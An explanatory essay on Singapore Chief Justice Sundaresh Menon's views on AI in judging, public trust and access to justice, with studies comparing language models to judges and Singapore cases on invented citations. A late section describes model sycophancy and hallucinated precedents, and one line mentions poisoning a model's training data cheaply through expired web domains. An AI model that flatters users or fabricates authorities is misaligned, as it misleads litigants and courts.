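# Sundaresh Menon on AI in judging and public trust in the courts

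## Who Menon is and why he ties AI to public trust

Sundaresh Menon, the Chief Justice of Singapore, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) may help courts with their work but that people should keep deciding cases. He judges both claims by whether the courts keep the public's trust. He has made this argument, often in hedged terms, in speeches and interviews from 2022 to 2026.

Menon became head of Singapore's judiciary on 6 November 2012. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *Retirement of Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon and Appointment of Justice Sushil Nair* that he would retire on 26 February 2027. It credited him with leading the courts' digital transformation and establishing the Singapore Judicial College, which trains judges. His successor, Justice Sushil Nair, spent 35 years as a lawyer before joining the bench in April 2025. In the Singapore Courts' release of the same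 title, Nair praised Menon for "embracing innovation while remaining faithful to enduring legal principles" but did not mention AI.

Menon's argument centers on adjudication, which means deciding a dispute or a criminal charge by finding the facts and applying the law to them. A judgment is a reasoned decision when the judge also states the grounds for the result, so that the parties can follow and challenge it. Generative AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, produces text or other content on request. It can write a document that closely resembles a reasoned decision, so it comes closer to the core of a judge's work than video links or electronic filing did.

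### Two roles, two ways of earning trust

In November 2024, Menon gave a conference of judges and court managers from 53 countries a full account of why trust matters. *Judicial Excellence in a Challenging World* (Menon, 2024) separates two roles of a judiciary. The adjudicative role is the traditional task of deciding each case fairly and on principle. The systemic role is the duty to build and run a justice system that people can reach and use. He thinks public trust depends on both, and that the systemic role is growing in importance.

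Menon starts from how little power courts have of their own, quoting Alexander Hamilton, the American statesman who wrote in 1788 that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". He says people obey a court that has ruled against them largely because they believe a fair and impartial system produced the judgment. He offers this as a premise and cites no data on compliance. It cannot be the whole explanation, since the threat of seizure or prison also makes people obey. But a weaker version is plausible, because a state can force a few reluctant losers to comply but would struggle to force all of them.

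In their adjudicative role, judges earn this trust by assessing the evidence impartially and applying legal principles openly. Menon concedes that individual judges sometimes get the answer wrong and that at least one party will usually leave unhappy. But all parties should at least be confident that the judge decided "honestly, diligently, fairly and impartially".

On Menon's account, an AI system that made fewer mistakes than a judge would not necessarily deserve more trust, because people also care about how a decision was reached and who took responsibility for it. He argues separately that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for it, and the link to trust is only as strong as that argument.

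Openness requires that people can read the courts' reasons. In an interview with reporters on 22 May 2026, which The Star published as *Truth decay, echo chambers a challenge for Singapore courts*, Menon acknowledged that a judgment of up to 100 pages may be beyond most readers. The courts therefore publish plain-language summaries of many cases alongside the judgments, and he said these had helped people understand the essential parts. But he also said that when he occasionally looks at social media, he finds many people commenting who have read only a headline, not the judgment or the summary. He did not think the problem was widespread, and he warned against overreacting to it.

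The summaries are part of a deliberate change of policy. Courts in Singapore, as elsewhere, had traditionally kept their distance from the public and explained their decisions only through their judgments. In *The Judiciary in a Changing World*, Menon (2025) dates the change to 2019, when researchers from the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, briefed the judiciary on falling trust in institutions. They warned that even a trusted court could lose public trust, and that if judges did not explain their work, others would control the story. The courts have since opened accounts on WhatsApp, Instagram and TikTok. The WhatsApp channel, which carries summaries a few sentences long, had 16,267 followers in February 2025. That is a modest number for a country of about six million people, though journalists also use the summaries and pass them on.

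The systemic role also supports trust, by making the courts accessible. A person who cannot afford a lawyer or understand the forms never sees the careful judge or the published reasons. If enough people are in that position, Menon argues, they will come to see the courts as serving only a privileged few. He calls even the best justice system "absolutely worthless" if those who need it cannot get access to it. He worries most about self-represented people, who go to court without a lawyer, because they now make up a significant share of actual and potential court users. Most of them will go to the lower courts. In 2023 Singapore's Supreme Court disposed of 12,266 cases, while the State Courts, which handle more everyday cases, disposed of 173,454.

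The systemic role is a reason to use more AI, since software can help many people at low cost, but the adjudicative role is a reason for caution, since the parties must be able to believe that a judge weighed their case. Menon had already connected the two roles in *Judicial Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, his keynote speech to the first Singapore-India Conference on Technology (2024). According to a summary in DIGITIMES, he said that preserving the rule of law should guide both roles, so that a "rule of technology" does not displace it. He called the replacement of human judges by "AI judges" a distant, even remote, possibility.

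### Truth decay

Menon also argues that trust matters more to courts now because of "truth decay", a term he takes from Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael Rich of RAND, an American research organisation. It covers four related trends: people disagree more about facts, the line between fact and opinion blurs, opinion and personal experience gain influence relative to fact, and people lose trust in sources of information they used to respect.

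Other institutions suffer from this too. In his March 2025 speech to doctors and hospital staff, Menon pointed to the rival claims that circulated about COVID-19. He considers courts especially exposed because their fundamental work is to pursue truth. A court might find that a driver went through a red light or that a supplier never delivered the goods, and the rest of the judgment depends on that finding. Someone who regards all such findings as opinion has little reason to accept the judge's over a neighbour's.

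The Star republished the May 2026 interview from The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper. In it, Menon said that if most people came to believe, "rightly or wrongly", that courts decide on something other than evidence, confidence in the courts would break down, and so would order in society. By this reasoning, a court could lose trust even if its use of AI harmed no decision, because the public believed that a machine was deciding. The court would therefore have to use AI soundly and let the public see that it does.

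Generative AI also adds to the problem from outside the courtroom, because it makes misleading material easy to produce and spread. Menon cites this as one reason courts need rules for AI in litigation. He also hopes that courts can help counter the problem. A reasoned decision shows the public how to get from evidence to a conclusion, so he thinks trust in courts can be "a powerful tool" against truth decay.

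The hope is harder to support than the worry, because people who have stopped trusting official sources are the least likely to read a judgment, as Menon's own remarks about social media suggest. Kavanagh and Rich were writing about American public life, as the subtitle of their report states, while Menon treats truth decay as a worldwide trend. But he reports that trust in Singapore's courts remains high, so for his own country the argument is a warning about what could happen.

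### The justice gap as a reason for more AI

The justice gap is the difference between the legal help people need and what they can get. Menon takes his main figures for it from the World Justice Project, an organisation that measures the rule of law around the world. In 2019 it estimated that 5.1 billion people, about two-thirds of the world's population, had unmet justice needs. Menon explains that these people mainly either faced obstacles to resolving basic civil and criminal problems or lacked the tools to protect their rights. He adds that the organisation reported in 2021 that the pandemic had made the crisis worse, and in 2023 that access to justice differed significantly with wealth and that the supply of legal services was not keeping up with demand.

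Menon sees public trust as a reason to bring AI into the courts, even though the technology is new and error-prone. The law is becoming more complex and the supply of lawyers is limited, so legal services have grown more expensive. For a small dispute, a lawyer can easily cost more than the claim is worth. Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals hear relatively simple cases, such as disputes over the sale of goods, for sums up to 20,000 Singapore dollars. People filed 9,113 claims there in 2022 and 10,288 in 2023. Menon says that most cases in the justice gap are small and routine like these, and that the people who bring them face procedures designed for lawyers and judges.

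In Menon's view, technology can help such people on a scale that would be impossible if courts relied "on human industry alone". His courts have therefore been developing an AI tool to help self-represented people prepare small claims. *The Role of Technology in Justice Systems*, his paper for a judicial conference in Korea, opens with the same reasoning. It describes the justice gap as a crisis that demands new solutions and discusses it alongside the rise of generative AI. Refusing AI altogether would thus also damage trust among the people the system already serves worst.

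The 5.1 billion figure shows that the need is vast but does not establish whether AI can meet it. It also includes people who lack a legal document or live somewhere dangerous, and a better claim form in Singapore does not help them. The 2025 speech contains no estimate of unmet legal need in Singapore itself. The tribunal figures cover only people who filed a claim, though the number who gave up before filing would matter most.

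### What surveys have measured

Menon often says that Singaporeans trust their courts, and in the 2024 address he cites three surveys in support. In a 2015 Ministry of Law survey, 92% of the Singaporeans surveyed had trust and confidence in the legal system. In a State Courts survey of court users that same year, 95% had confidence in the fair and effective administration of justice by those courts. In an Institute of Policy Studies study reported in March 2021, 82% of respondents had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the courts. Menon's note gives no sample sizes.

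All three results are high, and the differences between them aren't evidence of a decline because the surveys put different questions to different groups: one asked about the legal system as a whole, one polled only people who had used the State Courts, and one asked about confidence in the courts in general. Two of the surveys came from bodies with a stake in the answer, the ministry responsible for law and the courts themselves. The Institute of Policy Studies figure is probably the best single guide to public opinion, but it is more than five years old.

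A further limitation of the survey of court users is that it reached only people who had made it to court, while Menon's fear about access concerns people who had not. Satisfaction among users, however high, can't show what those people think. The same limitation applies to the surveys he mentioned to reporters in May 2026. In the account that The Star republished, those surveys show that court users generally leave feeling they have had a fair hearing, but he gave no figures. The remark is relevant to the adjudicative role because Menon thinks the parties should come away believing they had a fair hearing.

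The three surveys did not cover AI. All of them predate ChatGPT, and the respondents were judging courts in which humans made the decisions. High confidence in those courts fits Menon's view that people trust human judgment, but it fits equally well with the possibility that people trust the institution and would still trust it if software did more of the work. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to ask the public about particular uses of AI, or compare how people react to the same decision from a judge and from a machine.

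### The bicentennial speeches

Menon spoke about trust again in November 2026, when the courts celebrated 200 years since the Second Charter of Justice brought English law to Singapore. *Singapore commemorates Second Charter of Justice bicentennial* (So, 2026) covers the celebrations, which included a conference, a gala dinner and a special sitting of the Supreme Court. Four weeks before the celebrations, Menon had addressed AI directly in remarks that Thailand Business News carried as *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026).

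In his conference speech on 25 November, about relations between courts, government and Parliament, Menon gave an example that helps to explain what he means by the authority of a judgment. As Chua (2026) reports in *Judicial decision may prompt legislative action*, a minister had ordered the detention without trial of Tan Seet Eng, the alleged leader of a football match-fixing syndicate. The Court of Appeal set the order aside because the law allowed such detention only for conduct harmful in Singapore, and the minister's grounds did not establish that harm. The government detained Tan again under a new order that specified the harm. But the ministry also reviewed its other detentions and released three people without a court order. It could do so because the judges had given reasons that officials could apply to cases the court had never heard. The example concerns a government's respect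 for a ruling, not public trust, but both depend on people accepting a judgment that the court has little power to enforce.

At the gala dinner the next evening, Menon did speak of AI. Tham (2026), in *Chief Justice calls for greater cooperation, international support for rule of law*, reports that he described it as a question that judiciaries around the world are grappling with, and as one reason for judges to learn from colleagues abroad. He was careful not to promise too much from such cooperation. On trust at home, he said that justice must remain accessible, and he listed three ways to lower the barriers to it: simpler procedures, more support for self-represented people, and "the careful use of technology". He also wanted the judiciary to help smaller law firms adapt to AI.

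## Why he thinks judging should stay human

Menon gave his fullest reasons for human judging in a speech on judicial responsibility in New Delhi in April 2024. He began by noting that judges decide whether a person is guilty, how to punish an offender, and what should happen to the children of a broken family. Because these decisions affect people's lives so much, Menon argued, AI should not replace some parts of judging, "at least in certain fields", if people are to get justice and feel that they have got it.

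Three of his five reasons concern the process of judging, and the other two concern its outcomes. A dispute over children illustrates each one. Suppose a couple have divorced, and the mother wants to move with their children, aged seven and eleven, to a town where her parents can help look after them. The father wants the children to stay near him and their school.

### Five reasons and one family

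Menon begins with empathy. The parties should feel that the judge has heard them and understands what her decision may do to them. He thinks this matters most in family justice, where there is often no single correct answer. He describes the judge's work there in medical terms, as listening, diagnosing the real problem and prescribing a treatment that lets the family heal and move forward. In the example, the father may oppose the move mainly because he fears losing his place in the children's lives. A judge who notices this could let him have the children for the long school holidays, which he may find easier to accept than a bare ruling. Menon concedes that a machine might mimic empathy, but he thinks it is unlikely to exercise and convey genuine empathy.

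His next reason is that judging must reflect the values of the justice system. Society selects judges who have absorbed those values, whereas AI tools, he says, "are not imbued with these values". He finds the argument compelling for criminal law, which at its core expresses what a society is committed to defending. The argument is weaker in the case of the two parents, neither of whom has done anything wrong. It would be stronger if the father had been violent, because the order would then also show how seriously the courts take violence at home.

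Menon's argument from dignity comes from a November 2023 lecture by James Allsop, a former Chief Justice of the Federal Court of Australia. Allsop argued that accurate and consistent results only partly explain people's loyalty to a justice system. Their loyalty also comes from an "indefinable mixture" of the law and the judge's dutiful work on the case, done with a care that recognises the humanity of the people in front of her. For the parents, this would mean that another person had taken the trouble to understand their family before rearranging it. Menon says a machine cannot simulate this, "at least as far as I know".

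Menon argues that when deciding an outcome, judges often have to weigh considerations that can't be measured on a common scale, such as grandparents' help and a father's daily presence, which are both good for a child. The judge must also fit the order to these two children, and may have to decide whether their circumstances are exceptional enough to depart from earlier cases. Menon thinks this takes more than detecting patterns in existing data.

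The last reason is that judges develop the law. Sometimes a legal text supports several equally plausible readings, or an old rule no longer suits the society it serves. Suppose earlier decisions presumed that young children belong with their mother. The judge would have to choose whether to keep that presumption, and her choice would affect other families too, because past judgments are a source of law in common law systems such as Singapore's. Menon says such a choice must be "conscious, reasoned and forward-looking". Most family cases never raise such a question, so this reason applies to few disputes, though important ones.

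The five reasons therefore support human judging much more strongly in some kinds of case than in others. Most of them apply to a murder trial or a dispute over children, but perhaps only dignity applies to a claim for an unpaid repair bill, and not very strongly. The qualification about "certain fields" follows from the argument.

### How firm the position is

Menon's position has been firmest on criminal cases. On 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, he told a sentencing conference that Singapore's criminal courts were unlikely to start using AI tools in sentencing for some time. According to The Star's *S’pore not likely to use AI in sentencing in foreseeable future* (2022), he said that the practice remained contentious. He was predicting what his courts would do, and he left open what they should do if the controversy died down.

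Menon gave his reasons in Paris in May 2023, in *Legal Systems in a Digital Age*. He raised bias, opacity (the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its output) and what he called the humanity objection. Criminal courts take away people's liberty, and many people share "a deep conviction" that this power should stay with humans, who can show an appropriate degree of empathy. He concluded that Singapore's courts were unlikely to adopt AI in criminal adjudication in the foreseeable future, though they would keep studying it.

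In the same speech he was much more open to AI in simple civil cases. His example was an application for maintenance, the money that one family member must pay to support another. He said such cases are largely arithmetical and follow common patterns, and existing models could identify an appropriate outcome "with reasonable reliability". The humanity objection might not apply to them because the decision inflicts no significant hardship, or a court might meet it by letting either party ask a human judge to validate the algorithm's result.

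The claim about hardship is doubtful, because the amount of maintenance may determine whether a parent on a low income can pay the rent. The same divorce can also produce disputes over both money and children, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the New Delhi speech, where family justice is the main example of a field that needs empathy. Review by a human judge on request is the better answer, provided that the parties know about it and can afford to use it.

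Menon's later hedges about replacing human judges concern timing. In New Delhi he called it a distant prospect. In November 2025 he told judges and court leaders that it was "probably too early to speak of 'robot judges'" (Menon, 2025, *Judicial Leadership*). He would be unlikely to call the idea early if he thought it wrong in principle. In the same lecture he found it easy to imagine AI giving people a preliminary, non-binding assessment of how their dispute would probably end, as judges do in some countries to encourage settlement. Such an assessment would not replace a judgment, but parties who settle because of it never reach the judge, so the AI's assessment may be the only one they get.

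The Supreme Court of Singapore's release of 30 October 2026 places the same emphasis on human judgment as the New Delhi speech. But none of the speeches from 2022 to 2025 rules out AI decisions in every kind of case, and since 2023 he has described one kind where he might accept them.

### What stronger models could change

Several of the five reasons rest at least partly on what AI cannot do, and Menon has warned against relying on such limits. In Paris he recalled that, until recently, there was a wide consensus that AI would be unable to do work requiring creativity or social intelligence for the foreseeable future. He said generative AI was already starting to show or mimic those abilities. In November 2025 he told judges that models from Google and OpenAI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that the length of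 software tasks AI could complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. Models have improved considerably since then. The argument that they can only reapply existing knowledge is no longer safe, although a choice between two homes, unlike a mathematical problem, may have no correct answer.

In the notes to his New Delhi speech, Menon cites a 2023 experiment on perceived empathy by Eiichiro Watamura and three colleagues. Each participant watched one of four short clips of a fictitious criminal trial. In one, a human judge showed compassion towards the defendant, and in another he offered only objective opinions. For the other two, the researchers replaced the man with a humanoid robot and processed his voice to sound mechanical. Participants perceived the human judge as significantly more empathetic than the robot.

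The result fits Menon's view, but the study used an earlier kind of machine, a staged robot with an artificial voice. A current model can hold a fluent conversation with a distressed parent. The participants were spectators with nothing at stake. The finding Menon reports is also about perceived empathy rather than fairness, and a person could think a judge cold and still think the decision fair. The study's title, *Empathetic Robot Judge, We Trust You*, hints that a lack of empathy is only part of what shapes people's views of robot judges.

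Researchers have since compared the decisions of judges with those of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the best-known comparison, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges and on law students. The case, an appeal based on a real war crimes prosecution, came in four versions. The defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and precedent (earlier decisions on the same legal point) favoured one side or the other. A judge who strictly follows the law should be influenced by the precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant.

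GPT-4o and the students did that. The federal judges, by contrast, were influenced by the defendant's portrayal and followed the precedent less closely. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but still dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

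This result can be read in two ways, and the data don't show which is right. A Washington Post column, reproduced in part in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, described the choice as between the judges' "manifest fallibility" and their "superior wisdom". *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and the two scholars lightly edited, favors wisdom. If experienced judges are better at the job than students, a model that resembles the students lacks something. But that assumes experience improves this particular habit, when it might equally make judges more confident in ignoring the law.

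A further difficulty for Menon's argument is that the law told judges to disregard the sympathetic details in the war crimes case, while his point about weighing concerns details that the law tells them to consider, such as how close the eleven-year-old is to her father. A model could ignore the first kind and handle the second kind well. GPT-4o also dates from May 2024, so its resistance to prompting is poor evidence about current models, and no evidence for the summary's suggestion that AI "by its nature" cannot judge as people do. Posner made a more modest forecast in a later lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, where he said that AI was unlikely to replace human judges anytime soon.

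Researchers in Poland gave models a harder test of legal reasoning, the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 extracted formal information, such as dates and parties, with more than 97% accuracy, but all the models were severely deficient in substantive analysis. The best of them still wrote documents that could look professionally drafted to a non-expert, which is worrying for a court whose users are mostly non-experts. The models are well over a year old, though, and later ones may have overcome these deficiencies.

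Ordinary moral evaluation may be easier for AI than Menon assumes. To judge whether someone behaved properly, courts most often ask whether the behaviour was "reasonable", a standard that depends heavily on context. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research in which models replicated ordinary people's judgments quite accurately. That counts against the claim that models cannot make such evaluations, but it also raises the question of whose judgments they replicate. Many scholars caution that views of what is reasonable may differ between demographic groups, as Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco note in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). Predicting what most people would say about the two parents is also a different task from deciding what is best for their children.

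### Dignity and the person who answers for the decision

The argument from dignity would still hold if AI tools performed better. If it matters to the parents that another human being attended to their case, a machine could not give them that, even if it reached the same order with better reasons. Part of the argument from values survives too. It is too simple to say that AI tools have no values, because developers can train a model to follow stated ones. But a criminal conviction is partly a statement on the public's behalf, and the public has not chosen the model to speak for it. The same problem arises in developing the law. A model might draft an excellent new rule on where children should live, but people could still ask who gave it the authority to make one.

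Responsibility belongs with these reasons, although Menon does not list it among the five. When he discusses the dangers of relying too much on AI, he warns that judges undermine accountability if they cannot explain a tool's part in a decision. The underlying thought is that somebody should be able to say "I decided this, and here is why". Higher courts can overturn a judge's decision, and the judge has to defend it with reasons she actually holds. A ministry could appoint an official to answer for a machine's decisions, but he would be defending reasoning that was not his own.

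The argument from dignity has a weakness, though, because human judging does not guarantee dignity. A parent who waits a year for a hearing and then gets ten minutes from a tired judge has had a human decision without much of the care that Allsop describes. Allsop sees this problem, and Menon quotes him as locating the danger in "the human becoming the machine". The argument therefore supports a certain way of judging, and having a human make the decision is not enough.

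This matters for a practice that is already emerging, in which a language model helps write the court's opinion while the human judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) call these opinions "simulated judgments" in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, and group the objections to them as technical, epistemic (about what the judge really knows), procedural and concerned with legitimacy. Better models would resolve most of the technical objections but could make the epistemic ones worse, because a judge has less reason to go through the evidence herself when the draft is nearly always good. In the family case, she might sign a sensible order without ever forming a view of the father.

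Menon also reports that some people derive a "right to a human decision" from the argument about dignity. In his notes, he cites a 2023 lecture by the philosopher John Tasioulas and Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation. That article gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them if it is based solely on automated processing. The word "solely" leaves room for a great deal of AI assistance.

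A right to a human judge would also not rule out every decision by algorithm, because people can usually waive a right that exists for their own benefit. If the mother and father both preferred a quick decision from an algorithm about maintenance, they could waive the right, and Menon's Paris proposal, with a judge available on request, would be consistent with it. The children cannot waive the right, which is one reason to treat the dispute about where they live differently. In a criminal trial, the public has an interest as well as the defendant, so the defendant's consent would not be enough.

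### The case for AI judges

The case for handing decisions to AI starts with the faults of human judges. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a 2011 study of parole rulings by Shai Danziger and two co-authors, who found that the share of favourable rulings fell steadily during a session and rose again after the judges' meal breaks. The pattern does not prove that hunger changed any decision, since the cases heard just before a break may have differed from the others, but no prisoner should have to wonder whether it did.

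Evidence on consistency is more direct. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from 123 retired judges with sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. The researchers prompted the models in several ways, including with worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Menon values individualised justice, but that cannot explain why the judges disagreed. They all had the same offenders and the same facts, so the differences came from the judges themselves.

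Inconsistency between judges should trouble Menon in particular, because he measures courts by public trust. *The Judge Variable* (2025) quotes another researcher, Wu, who argues that inconsistency makes a judicial system seem less fair and erodes trust in it. An offender who learns that another judge in the same courthouse would have given him two years less has a reason to distrust the court, even if his own judge listened carefully.

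Speed is the other advantage. In the November 2025 lecture, Menon put China's caseload at 40 million and India's backlog at some 30 million cases, and said that courts could not meet a challenge of that size by insisting on ideal processes. He had just visited a court in Shenzhen where about a hundred judges and a small team of engineers had split the judicial task into components. The AI system there extracts the facts, issues and submissions and proposes ways to resolve the case. The judge still decides, but chooses from the options the system has prepared. Menon called the work "most impressive".

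He also said in New Delhi that technology matters most when it solves a problem in a new way. His example was the self-driving car, which has no robot at the wheel. By the same logic, an AI system would not need to resemble a judge to settle small disputes well, and its lack of empathy would be a drawback only where people needed empathy.

The claim about consistency holds only for one model in one set-up, and a court would first have to choose that model. *Assessing the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 models or set-ups as judges because anyone who wants to use one must pick from a very wide range. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that several models tested for human biases showed modest gains in fairness over people, but the results differed significantly between models and also varied from run to run. The models also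 showed an elevated tendency to see people as more moral because they had been victims, which could matter a good deal in a criminal trial.

A single model would also repeat its mistakes. Two judges who err in different directions do limited damage, and a higher court can correct them, but a flaw in a national system would affect every similar case until someone noticed. Outsiders might even plant such a flaw. A speaker on a Harvard Law School panel cited research by Google scientists suggesting that someone could insert a false fact into a model's training data for as little as 60 dollars by buying expired web domains. Low disparity also does not show that sentences are right. The study of retired judges used their average sentence as its benchmark, so a model could score well by repeating any errors the judges shared.

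Courts can also gain much of the benefit of AI while leaving decisions to judges. Menon suggests that AI could analyse trends in judges' rulings to reveal their blind spots, and the study of cognitive biases proposes software that flags an unusual sentence before the judge makes it final. A judge who has to explain why her sentence is twice the normal one will sometimes have a good reason, but at other times she will change it.

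That reply does little to address delay, because a judge who examines each case with the care Allsop describes needs time, and the software's warnings add to her work. For the parents arguing about where their children will live, the time is probably worth taking. For someone owed a few hundred dollars, who would otherwise wait years or give up, a prompt decision by software, with a judge available on request, could well be more respectful.

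## The risks he names and the limits his courts have set

Even when judges make the decisions, AI is still used in their cases. Lawyers and parties file documents that a chatbot helped to write, and judges may use software to search or summarize them. Most of Menon's warnings concern these ordinary uses.

### Invented cases

A hallucination is output from generative AI that looks credible but is false, such as an invented court case. Hallucinations usually reach court when a lawyer or party asks a chatbot for a supporting precedent and does not check the answer. A judge who relied on an invented precedent could decide the case wrongly, and later judgments might repeat the mistake.

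In his New Delhi speech, Menon asked judges to know the subject and the tools well enough to notice when something is wrong. As an example of safer use, a note to the speech cites the English judge Colin Birss, who put a ChatGPT summary in a judgment. The summary covered an area of law he already knew, so he could tell that it was acceptable. That test is demanding because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

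*Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (Tan, 2025) is the first reported Singapore decision on a lawyer's invented citation. Tan, a High Court assistant registrar, ordered the lawyer to personally pay the other side 800 Singapore dollars. After the opposing lawyer could not find the case, the lawyer who had cited it filed amended submissions and described the problem as a clerical error. He did not admit that the case did not exist until Tan questioned him, and he mentioned an AI tool only at a later hearing.

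The next lawyers to do this paid more. In *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another*, Mohan (2026) ordered two lawyers to pay 5,000 dollars each over two invented cases. One combined a real case name with the reference number of a different real case, so a reader could easily take it for genuine. Both bore on which side had to prove the legal status of a moneylender who had since died, a central question in the trial. The lawyers offered 1,500 dollars and asked to settle the matter privately. Mohan refused because the public and the profession had an interest in it, and he thought the sum too small to deter others.

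People without lawyers make the same mistake. Chua (2026), in *Judge calls man out for AI use over fictitious case*, reports that a magistrate criticised a man who had cited an invented case while seeking a protection order against his wife.

Such errors may become rarer. Justice Aidan Xu, who leads the Singapore courts' work on innovation, said in May 2026 that hallucinations were declining. He added in *The New Legal Order* (Xu, 2026) that the remaining mistakes were not much worse than those of lawyers in a hurry.

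### Opacity and biased data

Opaque AI tools weaken the reasons for a decision. Developers often keep their algorithms and data secret, and laypeople, including most judges in Menon's view, could not follow them anyway. If a tool contributed to a finding, the losing party cannot properly challenge its output and the judge cannot properly defend it. Menon therefore wants judges to understand the tools they use and be able to explain what part a tool played.

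Read strictly, that would rule out every large language model. *Keynote address by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon at TechLaw.Fest 2025* (Menon, 2025) describes AI's reasoning as still "inscrutable and mystifying to most of us", despite progress in explaining it. A more workable version would have the judge state what she gave the tool, what it returned and how she checked the result. This would be enough for a translation or a list of cases, which someone can compare with the originals, but not for a score predicting what a defendant will do, because she has nothing to compare it with. Asking the model to explain its output may not help, since a convincing explanation need not describe what produced that output.

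Menon illustrates the problem of biased data with COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Citing a guide for Australian judges, he reports that the tool was more likely to wrongly flag African American defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk.

Biased records can produce this pattern, but so can a tool whose labels mean the same thing for everyone, as the hypothetical figures below show. In both groups, 60% of people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk.

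| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend | 20 people, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 50 people, of whom 10 reoffend | 80 people, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Labelled high risk among those who do not reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Labelled low risk among those who reoffend | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

A harmless person in group A is three times as likely as one in group B to get the damaging label. This happens because more people in group A reoffend, or appear to if the police catch more of them. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters, and a judge looking at one defendant's score cannot see that there is a choice. On this problem, Menon mainly advises judges to be vigilant. Vigilance cannot be enough, because the problem shows up only across hundreds of cases, so a court would have to test the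 tool itself before letting judges use it.

### Relying too much on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Menon calls it "under-rated". In the September 2025 speech, he raised it alongside the British Post Office scandal, in which a fault in the Horizon accounting program led to false accusations of theft and fraud against hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices. Courts reversed many of the resulting convictions only years later.

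Menon used Horizon, which was not AI, to show that simple technology can carry high risks. The example also shows that a court can't avoid automation bias just by limiting its own software, because Horizon's faulty figures reached the courts as evidence.

Menon's remedy is independent verification, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. It is also hard to tell when verification is needed. In his paper for the Korean conference, he cites an experiment with 758 management consultants in which AI improved their work on tasks within its abilities but made it worse on tasks beyond them. The models have improved since then, but users still have to guess which tasks are beyond them.

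Menon's broadest fear is that judges will hand over the human part of their work to AI. AI can find and organise material much faster, and he wants judges to spend the time saved on listening and weighing, even if they are tempted to delegate those tasks too. He relies on judges' sense of professional duty to ensure this. Outsiders would find it difficult to check, because a judge who merely signed an AI draft could issue the same text as one who thought the case through. A court with a long backlog might also use the saved time to hear more cases instead.

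In *Response delivered at the Opening of The Legal Year 2026* (Menon, 2026), he also warned that lawyers who leave research and drafting to AI may lose the ability to check its work. He was speaking about lawyers, but the same loss of skill could affect judges, who are drawn from the profession.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Menon traces it to training that rewards models for being useful and supportive, and he warns that it can turn a sounding board into an "echo chamber". He raised it as a risk for lawyers, but a self-represented person is probably more exposed, because she may have nobody else to tell her that her claim is weak. She might reject a fair settlement because a chatbot agreed with her. A judge who asks a model to test her draft could be falsely reassured in the same way. Menon recommends better digital literacy and points lawyers to a guide on writing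 prompts, though he accepts that prompting has limits.

### Who answers for a document

The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024) is the country's main rule on AI in litigation. It took effect in all Singapore courts on 1 October 2024. It allows people to use generative AI for court documents but makes them fully responsible for the content, whether or not they are lawyers. They must check that every case they cite exists and supports their point, and they may not use one AI tool to confirm the output of another. They can use AI to write a first draft of a witness statement but not to create evidence.

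Nobody has to disclose that they used AI unless the court asks. If a judge has doubts, she can require the person to disclose it on oath, identify the passages concerned and explain how he checked them. For a breach, the court can order costs, disregard the document or, if the person is a lawyer, start disciplinary action.

In November 2025 Menon explained why the guide does not go further, although several other jurisdictions were issuing stricter rules. He said that the technology changes so fast that detailed rules would soon be out of date, that courts could not check every document, and that it was unclear whether they could reliably detect AI. His most fundamental reason was that people are responsible for what they file, whoever or whatever helped them. In his May 2026 interview with reporters, which The Star republished, he added that AI is now part of everyday software such as Microsoft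 Word, which makes its use nearly impossible to police.

The risk that rules will become outdated is a stronger objection to detailed regulation than to a one-line duty to disclose, although even a short rule would have to define AI use. The guide excludes software that only corrects spelling or grammar, a distinction that is hard to apply when the same program also rewrites sentences. The difficulty of policing the duty is a better objection, although many duties in litigation depend on honesty, and a lawyer who signs a false declaration risks his career.

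Menon's last reason against compulsory disclosure is his weakest. Responsibility mostly takes effect after the harm is done, whereas a declaration lets the judge and the other side know where to look beforehand. In both High Court cases the opposing lawyers found the invented citations, at their clients' expense. An opponent without a lawyer might not know how to look up a case.

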